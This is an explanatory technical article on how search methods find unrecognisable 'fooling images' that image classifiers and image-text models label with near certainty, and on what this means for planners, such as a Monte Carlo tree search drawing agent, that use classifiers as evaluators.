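# How search finds images that fool classifiers, and what this means for planners that use classifiers as evaluators

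## What classifier confidence measures and how a search can raise it

An image classifier takes a picture and gives each class in a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object, a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures, and they are very accurate on new pictures of the same sort. However, a search can find pictures that look to people like static or scribble but that a good classifier labels "meerkat" with near certainty. Many search methods need no knowledge of the network's inner workings, because they only change the picture repeatedly and check the network's output after each change.

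The problem extends beyond image labelling because engineers also use classifiers as evaluators, models whose scores determine which option a search or planner keeps. A planning loop proposes actions, predicts their results, scores those results with an evaluator and takes the action with the best score. If the evaluator gives its highest scores to meaningless results, the loop may well choose actions that produce them. Whether it does depends on what the score measures and how the search raises it.

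### From pixels to confidence

A program represents a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale scan of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784. The simplest classifiers have one weight for each combination of pixel and class. To compute a class's score, also called a logit, they multiply each pixel's value by its weight for that class, add up the products and add a constant. For ten digits, there are 7,840 weights and ten constants. Training adjusts these numbers. Deep networks first process the pixels through many layers, so their final weights apply to learned features instead of raw pixels, but they still produce one score per class.

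Scores can be negative or very large. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

confidence in class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_L))

Here z_i is the score of class i and L is the number of classes. Confidence in this sense is the probability the classifier assigns to any one class. Some works, such as *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), use the word only for the highest of these probabilities.

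Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, gives a picture scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the confidence in "cat" is 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. If the cat score rises to 12 and the others stay the same, its exponential becomes about 162,755 and the confidence rises to 0.99998. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident outputs to the exponential, which grows so fast that small additions to the scores can change the probabilities a great deal. Each extra point of lead multiplies the odds over a rival class by about 2.7, so with only one rival, a lead of 9.2 points is enough for a confidence of 99.99%.

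| Cat, dog and horse scores | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 12, 1, 0 | 0.99998 |
| 2, −9, −10 | 0.99998 |
| −98, −99, −100 | 0.67 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, as the table shows. A search can therefore raise the confidence in "cat" from 0.67 to 0.99998 without adding any evidence for a cat, by finding a picture that lowers the dog and horse scores by ten points. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted images that show what a network has learned about a class. They maximised the raw score, because a search on the probability can succeed by pushing the other classes down. Similarly, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that a fall in one class's probability may mean less evidence for that class or more evidence for a rival.

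Softmax also hides how extreme the scores are. If every other class scores 0, a top score of 100 and one of 4,000 both print as a confidence of 1 at ordinary decimal precision. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) warns that optimised images can have scores higher than any natural image could reach, and the confidence won't show it. If the optimisation raises two classes together, as in the table's fifth row, the result even looks like uncertainty between them.

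### No answer for "none of these"

Given a picture of an aeroplane, the three-class classifier still outputs three shares that add up to 1. The closest it can get to "none of these" is an even split, and ordinary training does nothing to produce one for aeroplanes. Training reduces a penalty for each training picture, equal to minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. This penalty is 0.41 at a confidence of 0.67 and almost zero at 0.99998. Every training picture has a correct label on the list, so training never applies the penalty to pictures that have none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the aeroplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. Even an even split would be hard to interpret, since a photograph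 of a cat, a dog and a horse together could also produce one.

The obvious repair is to add a class for images that belong to none of the others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an extra output for a "rubbish class" as the traditional approach. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) proposes replacing softmax with OpenMax, which can return "unknown". Someone has to supply examples for an extra class, and Li and colleagues argue that it helps only when those examples resemble the images from outside the known classes that turn up later. Search looks like a hard case for this remedy because it can generate images that nobody thought to include.

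Calibration does not make confidence reliable on pictures built by a search either. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the pictures it labels with 90% confidence, 90% of the labels are right. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* defines this proportion over the data distribution, which roughly means over pictures that arise in the same way as the test pictures. A picture that a search built to reach 90% confidence did not arise that way, so even perfect calibration implies nothing about whether its label is right.

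Confidence is still useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel stress that it tends to be lower on misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs than on correctly classified ones, which is often enough to flag such inputs. But that tendency holds across inputs that nobody had selected for high confidence. A search does select for high confidence, so it will pick out the misclassified or out-of-distribution inputs that score highly, if it can reach them.

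### Fooling images and small-perturbation examples

An adversarial input is one that someone finds by optimising against a model to make it make a mistake. Adversarial images come in two main kinds, which raise different questions.

To find a small-perturbation example, the search starts from a picture x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a picture x′ that gets a different label while the distance D(x, x′) stays below a small limit ε. D is often the largest change to any single pixel. If ε is small enough, people see no difference between the two pictures, but the label changes from, say, "lion" to "library". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the limit assumes a small change under D leaves the true class the same, so the label should stay the same too.

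*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term "fooling image" for an image that people cannot recognise as any familiar object but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. A fooling image needs no original, so the search can start from noise or a blank canvas, and no distance limit applies. The search usually tries to raise the network's confidence in a particular class, called the target class. An attack on a photograph can also have a target class, but often any wrong label will do.

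A program can check a small-perturbation example by measuring its distance from the original image, whose true label carries over. But for a fooling image, a person has to judge whether it qualifies, and their judgement can depend on whether they already know the classifier's label.

A classifier protected against one kind of image may still be fooled by the other. It could in principle keep its label under every change of up to ε to every natural photograph and still label static as a lion, because static is more than ε away from every such photograph. Both kinds reveal blind spots, which are regions of inputs where the classifier is confident and wrong.

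### Searching with and without gradients

Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the target score, which gives how quickly the score rises or falls as each pixel's value increases. Gradient ascent on an image holds the weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score. Simonyan and colleagues maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², the score of class c for image I minus a penalty on large pixel values.

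Black-box search uses only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues distinguish degrees of such access. The searcher may get all the probabilities or just the winning label, and may have a limited number of queries. Probabilities make the task much easier because the searcher can see small improvements, such as a rise in the target class from 0.002 to 0.003, that don't change the winning label. Searching without gradients takes more queries. Estimating a full gradient by altering one number at a time would take 196,608 trials for a single colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, while one backward pass through the network gives the same information. Black-box methods mostly avoid this by making random changes and keeping the useful ones.

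Evolution, tree search and random sampling all repeatedly propose candidates, score them with the classifier, and keep what scored well. The simplest version keeps a single image x, changes it at random to get x′, and replaces x with x′ if the classifier's confidence in the target class is higher for x′. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of images and makes new ones from those that scored well. Pure random sampling draws every candidate independently and keeps the best. Tree search keeps statistics on partial sequences of actions.

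In all of these, the classifier's score is the only link to the target class, and no step checks whether the image looks like a meerkat. The search scores a change that makes the picture more like a meerkat the same as one that moves it into a blind spot, if both raise the confidence by the same amount. Which kind of change is more common depends partly on the classifier and partly on the candidates the search proposes.

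### What the encoding contributes

An encoding is the way a search represents an image, and it determines which images the search can reach. The most direct encoding uses one number per pixel. It can represent any image, but random changes to separate pixels mostly produce static. With 256 grey levels, there are about 10^1888 possible 28-by-28 images, and hardly any of them show anything recognizable.

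Indirect encodings make some kinds of image easier to produce than others. One that Nguyen and colleagues use is the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because the same function computes every pixel, changing one part of it changes many pixels together. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the picture symmetric from left to right, and passing it through a sine wave makes patterns repeat. Other encodings describe an image as pen strokes, which can only produce lines, or as the settings of a generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers into a natural-looking picture.

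The look of a fooling image depends partly on the search that produced it. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the rich geometric structure of the CPPN images to assumptions in the search procedure, and deny that such structure is especially able to cause false positives. When two searches against the same classifier return very different images, their encodings are the first thing to compare.

### Monte Carlo tree search

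Some searches build a picture through a sequence of actions, as a pen does. With ten possible moves at each step, a drawing of 100 moves has 10^100 variants, far too many to try. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom named in 2006 and which became widespread in programs that play Go, samples this space unevenly. It grows a tree whose nodes are states (the drawing so far) and whose branches are actions, and it spends more simulations on branches that have scored well or that it has tried little. Akten and Grierson (2016), in *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks*, who built a drawing agent on it with a classifier as evaluator, set out four steps:

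1. Selection. Start at the root, which is the current state, and move down from child to child until reaching a node that still has untried actions.
2. Expansion. Add one of those untried actions to the tree as a new child.
3. Rollout. From the new child, take random actions until the sequence ends or reaches a set depth, and score the result.
4. Backpropagation. Pass the score back up the path to the root, updating the visit count and value of every node on the way. (Neural-network training uses the same word for a different calculation.)

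The program repeats these steps until it runs out of time or simulations. It then takes a real action, usually the one that leads to the root's most visited or highest-reward child, and plans again from the new state.

During selection, the program moves to the child with the highest value of

v/n_c + k·sqrt(2·ln(n_t)/n_c)

Here v is the total reward from simulations through that child, n_c is the number of visits to the child, and n_t is the number of simulations through its parent. The fraction v/n_c is the child's average reward so far. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the child and grows slowly as it visits the child's siblings instead. The constant k weights this bonus. Akten and Grierson give its theoretical value as √2 and add that people usually choose it empirically.

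Suppose k = 1 and the parent has had 12 visits. Child A has a total value of 6 over 10 visits, and child B has 1 over 2. A's average is higher, 0.6 against 0.5, but its bonus is 0.705 and B's is 1.576. Adding the bonuses gives about 1.305 for A and 2.076 for B, so the program chooses B. If every further simulation through B scored 0.2, the program would choose B four times in a row before switching to A. With k below about 0.11, it would have chosen A instead.

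In a game such as noughts and crosses, a rollout can run to the end, where the rules determine the reward, usually 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For longer problems, the rollout stops at the depth limit and needs an estimate of the outcome, which can be a classifier's confidence in the target class. With a thousand classes, though, early rollouts may all score around 0.001. Bonuses the size of those above would be much larger than the average scores, so the program would spread its simulations almost evenly until some branch began to score noticeably higher. It would then concentrate its simulations on that branch, whether the branch's drawings had started to resemble the target or had only reached a blind spot.

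## Evolved images that classifiers label with near certainty

Nguyen and colleagues used evolution to find images that raised a classifier's confidence in each of its classes. They hoped to get recognisable pictures, and used an encoding with which people had already bred images of familiar things. For most classes, the search instead produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

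They attacked two networks, both now long out of date. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, was trained on the 60,000 training images of the MNIST dataset and got 0.94% of new digits wrong. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes, and its first choice was wrong for 42.6% of new photographs.

### One champion per class

Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that evolves images for all the classes at once, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would need a separate run for each class. MAP-Elites keeps an archive containing the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks an image from the archive at random, mutates it and runs the classifier once to get the new image's confidence for every class. The new image then replaces the stored image for each class in which it has higher confidence.

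Suppose the starfish champion scores 0.30 for starfish. A mutated copy scores 0.28 for starfish and 0.06 for sea anemone, where the current champion scores 0.04. A search for starfish alone would discard the copy, but MAP-Elites makes it the new sea anemone champion. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving one class at a time gives the same results but takes more computing.

The pixel encoding starts with a random number for every grey or colour value. Each mutation changes about a tenth of these numbers at first, and this proportion halves every 1,000 generations.

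With the pattern-network encoding (CPPN), evolution changes the small network that computes the image's colours. The first CPPNs have no hidden nodes, so their images are very simple. Evolution then adds nodes, rewires them, and alters their weights and functions. This encoding can produce recognisable pictures. On the website PicBreeder, visitors choose which CPPN images become the parents of the next generation, and AlexNet's top label for a resulting image is often related to the name its breeders gave it.

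### Digits, then photographs

With the pixel encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPNs took only a few generations to reach the same confidence. Their images have more strokes but still don't look like digits. Some patterns do recur from run to run. For example, images labelled 1 tend to contain vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

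Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet had overfitted its small dataset, and that a network trained on far more images might be harder to fool. AlexNet was indeed harder to fool with the pixel encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though evolution still reached 99% or more in 45 of them. The mutation schedule may partly explain the low median. If the mutation rate kept halving as described, the average mutation changed fewer than one of an image's 196,608 numbers after generation 15,000, so the last quarter of the run can't have added much.

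CPPNs did much better, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs as 60.3% over all 50,000 validation images and 86.7% over those it labels correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject the median CPPN image would therefore also reject more than half of the photographs that AlexNet labels correctly.

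Many of the CPPN images contain some features of their target class. The starfish image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image has red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that separate the class from the other 999, and didn't have to assemble them into an object. Different runs found different features for the same class. Within a run, closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often had similar images. This is to be expected, since a mutated copy of one class's champion can become the champion of a related class.

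The images also tend to repeat one element many times. This could reflect the encoding, since CPPNs produce repetition easily, or the extra copies could be raising the score. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence fell, but only a little. They conclude that these networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features instead of the overall structure of objects, because a network that had learned the structure should be less confident when given an endless grid of remote-control buttons. The drop in confidence supports this conclusion, but its small size suggests that most of the confidence did not depend on the copies they removed.

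Evolving CPPNs did not produce high-confidence images for cats and dogs, of which ImageNet has an unusually large number of breeds. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations but did not test between them. AlexNet may have overfitted these classes less because it had seen more images of them than of most others. The other explanation is that softmax may make high confidence harder to reach for these classes, because an image has to score high for one breed, such as Japanese spaniel, and low for similar ones, such as Blenheim spaniel.

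### Other networks, and three networks at once

Many images evolved to fool one network also fool another, which suggests that evolution is not just exploiting accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images against one and showed them to the other. The second network gave the same top label as the first to 64.4% of the images for the ImageNet pair and 46.0% for the digit pair. High confidence carried over less well, with only 6.1% of the ImageNet images receiving 99% or more from both networks. When the labels matched, the network used in the search nearly always gave the higher confidence.

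Transfer was weaker between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be around 0.1%. So the search exploits some features that many networks share and others that work only on the network it queries.

An obvious defence is to require an image to score highly on several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average of 90% or more. These images fooled all three networks, since an average that high requires at least 70% from each. The median of 65.2% is harder to interpret, because two nearly certain networks and a third with almost no confidence in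 the class would also average about two thirds. CaffeNet is also a minor variant of AlexNet, which made the test weaker than one with three unrelated networks, but the search still reached 90% for almost a quarter of the classes.

### Retraining with a "fooling image" class

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a class for fooling images. They evolved CPPN images against a network, added them to the training set under the new label, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and then evolved images against the new network.

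This failed on digits. Each network learned to reject the old fooling images, but evolution found new ones. The first round added 6,000 fooling images and each later round added 1,000, until they made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

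On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new class had 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. The error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are also simple strokes on a plain background. They then showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable PicBreeder images it had never seen, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class.

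That result supports their explanation, but it also makes the defence less impressive, because the network seems to have learned to detect the CPPN style whether or not the image shows anything. As an evaluator, it would penalise a good butterfly drawn with a CPPN almost as readily as nonsense. The 11.7% median against CPPNs is also weak evidence of how the network would perform against a search with a different encoding.

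### Whether people recognise the images

In 2015, the claim that people cannot recognise these images rested largely on the researchers' own judgement. Zhou and Firestone tested this claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. They recruited 200 people online for each experiment on the 2015 images.

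In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of the CPPN images one at a time, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They could have done this by noticing that an orange-yellow blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so the second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, in this case "pretzel". 91% of participants chose AlexNet's first choice more often than not. In a third experiment, participants had all 48 labels to choose from, and 88% of them did better than chance. The proportion was 90% when the researchers didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?", with the same list of labels. Even with eight images of static, 81% of participants matched images to labels better than chance.

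Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, first object to how Zhou and Firestone measured whether people agreed with the classifier more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so anyone with two matches counted as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass by this standard. The average participant in the 48-label experiment matched AlexNet on 4.86 images, or about 10%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half of the images.

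Agreement also varied widely between images. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, depict their class, but on 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. The images in between have a colour or shape that fits the machine's label and several others equally well.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, again with 200 people in each. In the first, participants chose among four labels for each of ten of the images, so guessing would give 25% agreement with AlexNet. When the three wrong labels were random, participants agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. AlexNet labels one image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, since the researchers chose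 the competing labels because they suited the picture. But AlexNet had all of those labels available too, and its confidence in "volcano" was above 99%.

The choice of images affected participants' agreement with the classifier as much as the choice of labels did. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class. When Dujmović and colleagues used the one that a separate group had judged least like its class, agreement fell below chance. For images of static evolved to fool LeNet, agreement was at chance. Dujmović and colleagues also used gradients to make new static images that fooled AlexNet and a more recent network, and participants did not match any of these images to its label significantly more often than chance.

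The two groups disagree more about human vision than about the images. Zhou and Firestone concede that people would be unlikely to name the target class without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is one. On either account, most of these images are still fooling images. The chain-link fence is not, so a few of the successes counted in the 88.11% median are not errors. It also seems that AlexNet's score often tracked a visible feature, such as a colour or a texture, and that its confidence was far higher than that feature could justify.

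Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that people will tend to see the resemblance in adversarial images that are visible, robust and able to fool many networks. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. People agreed with the networks above chance when the wrong labels were random and below chance when they were competitive, much as before. But one of the researchers had first removed any images that actually showed their class. Those images would have favoured the conjecture most, so the experiment doesn't settle it.

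### Vision transformers and image-text models

Newer networks are much more accurate than AlexNet, but they are not reliably harder to fool. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran both of the 2015 searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network like AlexNet, but deeper. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them using attention, the mechanism used in language models.

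They added their own hill-climbing search, also called SPOOF, which keeps a random change only if it raises the confidence in the target class. The search starts from a black canvas and makes 50,000 attempts per class, each changing one colour value of one pixel. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, in per cent.

| Search and evaluations per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
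|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2,000 (as in 2015) | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| CPPN, 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| Pixels, 8,000 (as in 2015) | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Pixels, 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

The AlexNet column shows that the network's apparent resistance to static in the 2015 results depended on the search's settings and length. With the original settings, Gupta and colleagues got medians close to those from 2015. With a larger population and more generations, the pixel encoding reached 99.91%, slightly above the CPPNs. The encoding still greatly affected the speed of the search and the look of the images.

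The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest of the three networks to fool with pixels. The 2015 pixel search had little effect on AlexNet but fooled ViT-B/16 in all 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 was the hardest for both evolutionary searches. SPOOF reached a median of 98.02% on ResNet-50, but the mean was only 79.53%, so a fair number of classes scored much lower. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%.

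SPOOF's images are also harder to explain as poor drawings of their targets. The search changed between 1.25% and 3.62% of the canvas, depending on the network, and left scattered coloured dots on a black background. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether people could match these images to their labels.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment, with 10,000 training images in a fooling class. Only ResNet-50 benefited much, and only against the pixel search, whose median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. SPOOF, with three times its earlier budget, reached medians above 97% on all three retrained networks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection. That seems too strong, because they retrained only the final layer and left the features that the search exploits unchanged, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained an entire network for about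 ten days. It would be fairer to conclude that adding a fooling class to an already trained network does little.

Many current systems do not use a fixed list of classes. CLIP, an image-text model, is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a program compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a meerkat" and picks the closest caption. The similarity is a cosine, with a maximum of 1, so a search for images that fool CLIP tries to raise this similarity instead of a confidence.

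*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly the same hill climb against OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, starting from a white canvas. After 50,000 attempts per class, the target caption ranked first among all 1,000 captions for 94.1% of the targets. The search changed about 440 of the 150,528 colour values, or 0.29%. Similarity to the target caption averaged 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. The same number of random dots performed near chance, so the gain came from the search.

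The attack also worked on DINOv3, a 2025 model that learns from images alone, so training on language is not the cause. Each target was the average embedding of 50 real photographs of a class, and the search put the right class first for 85.8% of targets. The rate was 96.5% for a smaller version of DINOv3 and 72.5% for a larger one. Larger models may be harder to fool, but three models tested at one fixed budget are thin evidence for a trend.

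SPOOK's images rarely transfer to other classifiers. DINOv3 ranked the intended class first for only 0.6% of the images made for OpenCLIP, and a version of OpenCLIP with a different patch size did so for 1.1%. The 2015 CPPN images transferred far better between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, perhaps because they contained stitching and buttons that other networks had also learned to detect. Mild JPEG compression or a small crop also stops most of SPOOK's images from fooling the classifier. Neither weakness hinders a search that scores every candidate with the same model and keeps the exact image it scored.

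A single image can score highly for many captions. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, took the titles of ten famous artworks and searched for an image that maximised its lowest similarity to any of them. Using gradients, they found an unrecognisable image that CLIP scored at 0.54 or 0.55 for every title. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, so a search engine built on this model would rank the unrecognisable image above the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica* in searches for those titles. A black-box evolutionary search through the settings of an image generator reached 0.32 to 0.38, which still equalled or beat the originals. Freiberger and colleagues connect this to a known gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Even a well-matched photograph and caption reach a similarity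 of only about 0.3, which leaves a wide range of higher scores for a search to reach.

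## A drawing agent that plans with a classifier as its evaluator

The searches described so far change an image and keep the version that scores higher. Akten and Grierson instead put a classifier inside a planning loop, where its confidence determined which way a pen moved next. When the evaluator was a classifier that worked well on photographs, the pen covered the canvas in scribble that the classifier labelled "meerkat" with near certainty.

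Akten and Grierson wanted a program that could draw with a person. The user would name a class, such as "cat", and the agent would draw a different cat each time. If the user pushed the pen off course, the agent would change its plan and still end up with a cat. They did not give the agent a picture to copy, because it would have kept steering back to that picture whatever the user did. A classifier looked like a better evaluator because it should accept any drawing of a cat.

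### How the agent chooses a move

The agent resembles the "turtle" in Logo, a programming language in which commands to move and turn steer a drawing cursor. At each step it picks a speed and a turn. Akten and Grierson's example configuration has two speeds, 0 and 2, and seven turns, from 30 degrees one way to 30 degrees the other in steps of 10, which makes 14 actions. At speed 0, six of the actions turn the pen on the spot and one does nothing.

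There are 14^100, or about 10^115, possible sequences of 100 actions. Many of them draw the same line, since a left turn on the spot followed by a right turn cancels out, but there are still far too many drawings to check, so the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, with random rollouts to a depth of about 100. After each rollout, the program renders the whole line, both real and simulated, as a bitmap and passes the classifier's confidence in the target class back up the tree as the reward.

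In Akten's doctoral thesis, *Deep Visual Instruments* (2021), the search has a limited time per step, for example 100 milliseconds, in which it runs hundreds or even thousands of simulations. The pen then makes the move that the search visited most often. Each round of planning starts from whatever is on the canvas, so a user's interference needs no special treatment.

Even a thousand simulations do not reach far into the tree. There are 14 first moves, 196 pairs and 2,744 triples, so a search that spread its simulations evenly would run out of them partway through the third move. The rest of each simulated path is random. In effect, the agent rates an action by the classifier's average confidence in the current drawing with a random, wandering line added, and the classifier hardly ever scores the drawing without one.

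### Three classifiers as evaluators

Akten and Grierson tried three classifiers with this planner. The simplest was logistic regression, which applies weights directly to the raw pixels and has no hidden layers. The second was a network similar to LeNet, with two stages of small filters that slide across the image to detect strokes in many positions. The third was Inception-v3, a much deeper network from Google that was among the best photograph classifiers of its day.

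| Evaluator | Training images | Accuracy | Published drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST digits | About 90% | A clear 3, at 100% confidence |
| LeNet-style network | MNIST digits | 99.2% | None |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | Up to 96.42%, counting any of its top five labels | Scribbles: "meerkat" at 99.999%, "white wolf" at 97.8% |

With logistic regression, the agent drew digits that people could easily read, though without much variety. Akten reports that in every experiment with Inception-v3, the pen wandered around the canvas and left what looked like random noise.

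After "meerkat", Inception-v3's next four labels for the first scribble were mongoose, hyena, Egyptian cat and cheetah. For the white wolf scribble, they were timber wolf, Arctic fox, Samoyed and West Highland white terrier. Akten and Grierson find it interesting that these labels are related. The scribbles may share some feature with the animals, perhaps a texture a little like fur. But the related labels are weak evidence of resemblance, because a network probably uses much the same features for a mongoose as for a meerkat, so a drawing that exploits those features will raise both scores. The network also had almost no confidence in the lower-ranked labels. Its confidence in "meerkat" was 99.999%, which means the meerkat score must be at least 11.5 points above the mongoose score.

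Akten concludes that image classifiers became worse evaluators as they became more complex and accurate. He attributes this mainly to invariance. Training teaches a deep network to give an object the same label when it moves, turns, changes size or is covered in noise. This helps with photographs, but it also makes the network accept more images as examples of each class. Logistic regression tolerates very little of this variation, so it recognizes a 3 only if the digit is about the right size and in about the right place.

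Invariance better explains why the drawings vary than why they look like nonsense. A classifier that recognises a 3 anywhere on the canvas accepts more drawings, but the extra ones are still 3s. A noise-tolerant network can correctly label a photograph of a meerkat that has been scribbled over, but this does not imply that it will label the scribble alone as a meerkat. Akten and Grierson's other explanation, that the training data contained no unnatural images, seems more relevant here.

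The evidence that accuracy itself was the problem is also weak. Akten and Grierson changed the classifier, the training images, the number of classes and the difficulty of the subject between the readable 3 and the scribbled meerkat. The fair comparison is between the two digit classifiers, but they published no drawing made with the LeNet-style network. They said only in general terms that drawings made with the deeper models mostly looked like noise. This is plausible, because Nguyen and colleagues fooled LeNet with static. However, their search could set every pixel separately, which an agent drawing with a pen can't do.

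### Whether the classifier or the search failed

Akten and Grierson attribute the failure to the classifier rather than to the tree search or the connection between the two. Their main evidence is that the same planner drew a clear 3 when logistic regression supplied the score. The planner also succeeded on the meerkat in the narrow sense that it raised the confidence to 99.999%, so a better search could hardly have increased the score.

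But the 3 is a poor control for the meerkat. Handwritten digits are pen lines, and a 3 is a single stroke, so the agent's pen can easily draw something close to the training images. Logistic regression also helps, because it gives each pixel a fixed weight for or against each digit. The pen has to move between favourable pixels without crossing too many unfavourable ones, and the easiest way to do this may be to trace a 3. The digit runs therefore show that the planner can find a good drawing when one is easy to find. A meerkat is much harder to draw in one continuous line, and it is unclear whether this planner could do it even with a perfect evaluator.

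A rival explanation is that the encoding is at fault. Inception-v3 learned from photographs, and a thin line on a blank canvas cannot reproduce fur, sand or shading. No sequence of the 14 actions produces anything like a natural photograph, so every drawing, even a good one, lies outside the training data. On this view, the mistake was using a photograph classifier to judge line drawings, since there was little reason to expect it to rank a good line drawing of a meerkat above a scribble.

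A small hobby project, *Generative Generators* (2023), is consistent with this. It used an evolutionary search to adjust the 36 settings of a program that draws a simple branching tree, aiming to raise the similarity CLIP gave between the drawing and a caption. For "oak tree", the search found brown bark and green leaves. For "palm tree", it found a straight, narrow trunk but coloured the picture like a beach, presumably because photographs of palm trees often show beaches. The author thinks such crude images are well outside CLIP's training distribution and that CLIP probably struggles to identify a tree in them at all. He adds that the search can still work, because CLIP only has to rank one poor tree above another.

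The encoding explanation accounts for the classifier's errors better than it accounts for its confidence. A classifier could give every unfamiliar drawing a low confidence for every class, and the agent would then have found nothing worth pursuing. Inception-v3 instead assigned near-certain confidence. That is a fault in an evaluator even if its designers never meant it for drawings, so Akten and Grierson are at least partly right. It also isn't obvious in advance that classifiers trained on photographs must fail on drawings. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) treats whether networks trained without art can generalise to it as an empirical question.

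A simple test would help separate the two explanations. A person could draw a meerkat with the agent's pen and show the drawing to Inception-v3. If the classifier's confidence were low, the agent could not have succeeded by drawing well, and the problem would lie in the combination of pen and classifier. If the confidence were high, a good drawing would have scored about as well as the scribble, and the agent missed it because the score did not favor one over the other. Akten and Grierson report no such test.

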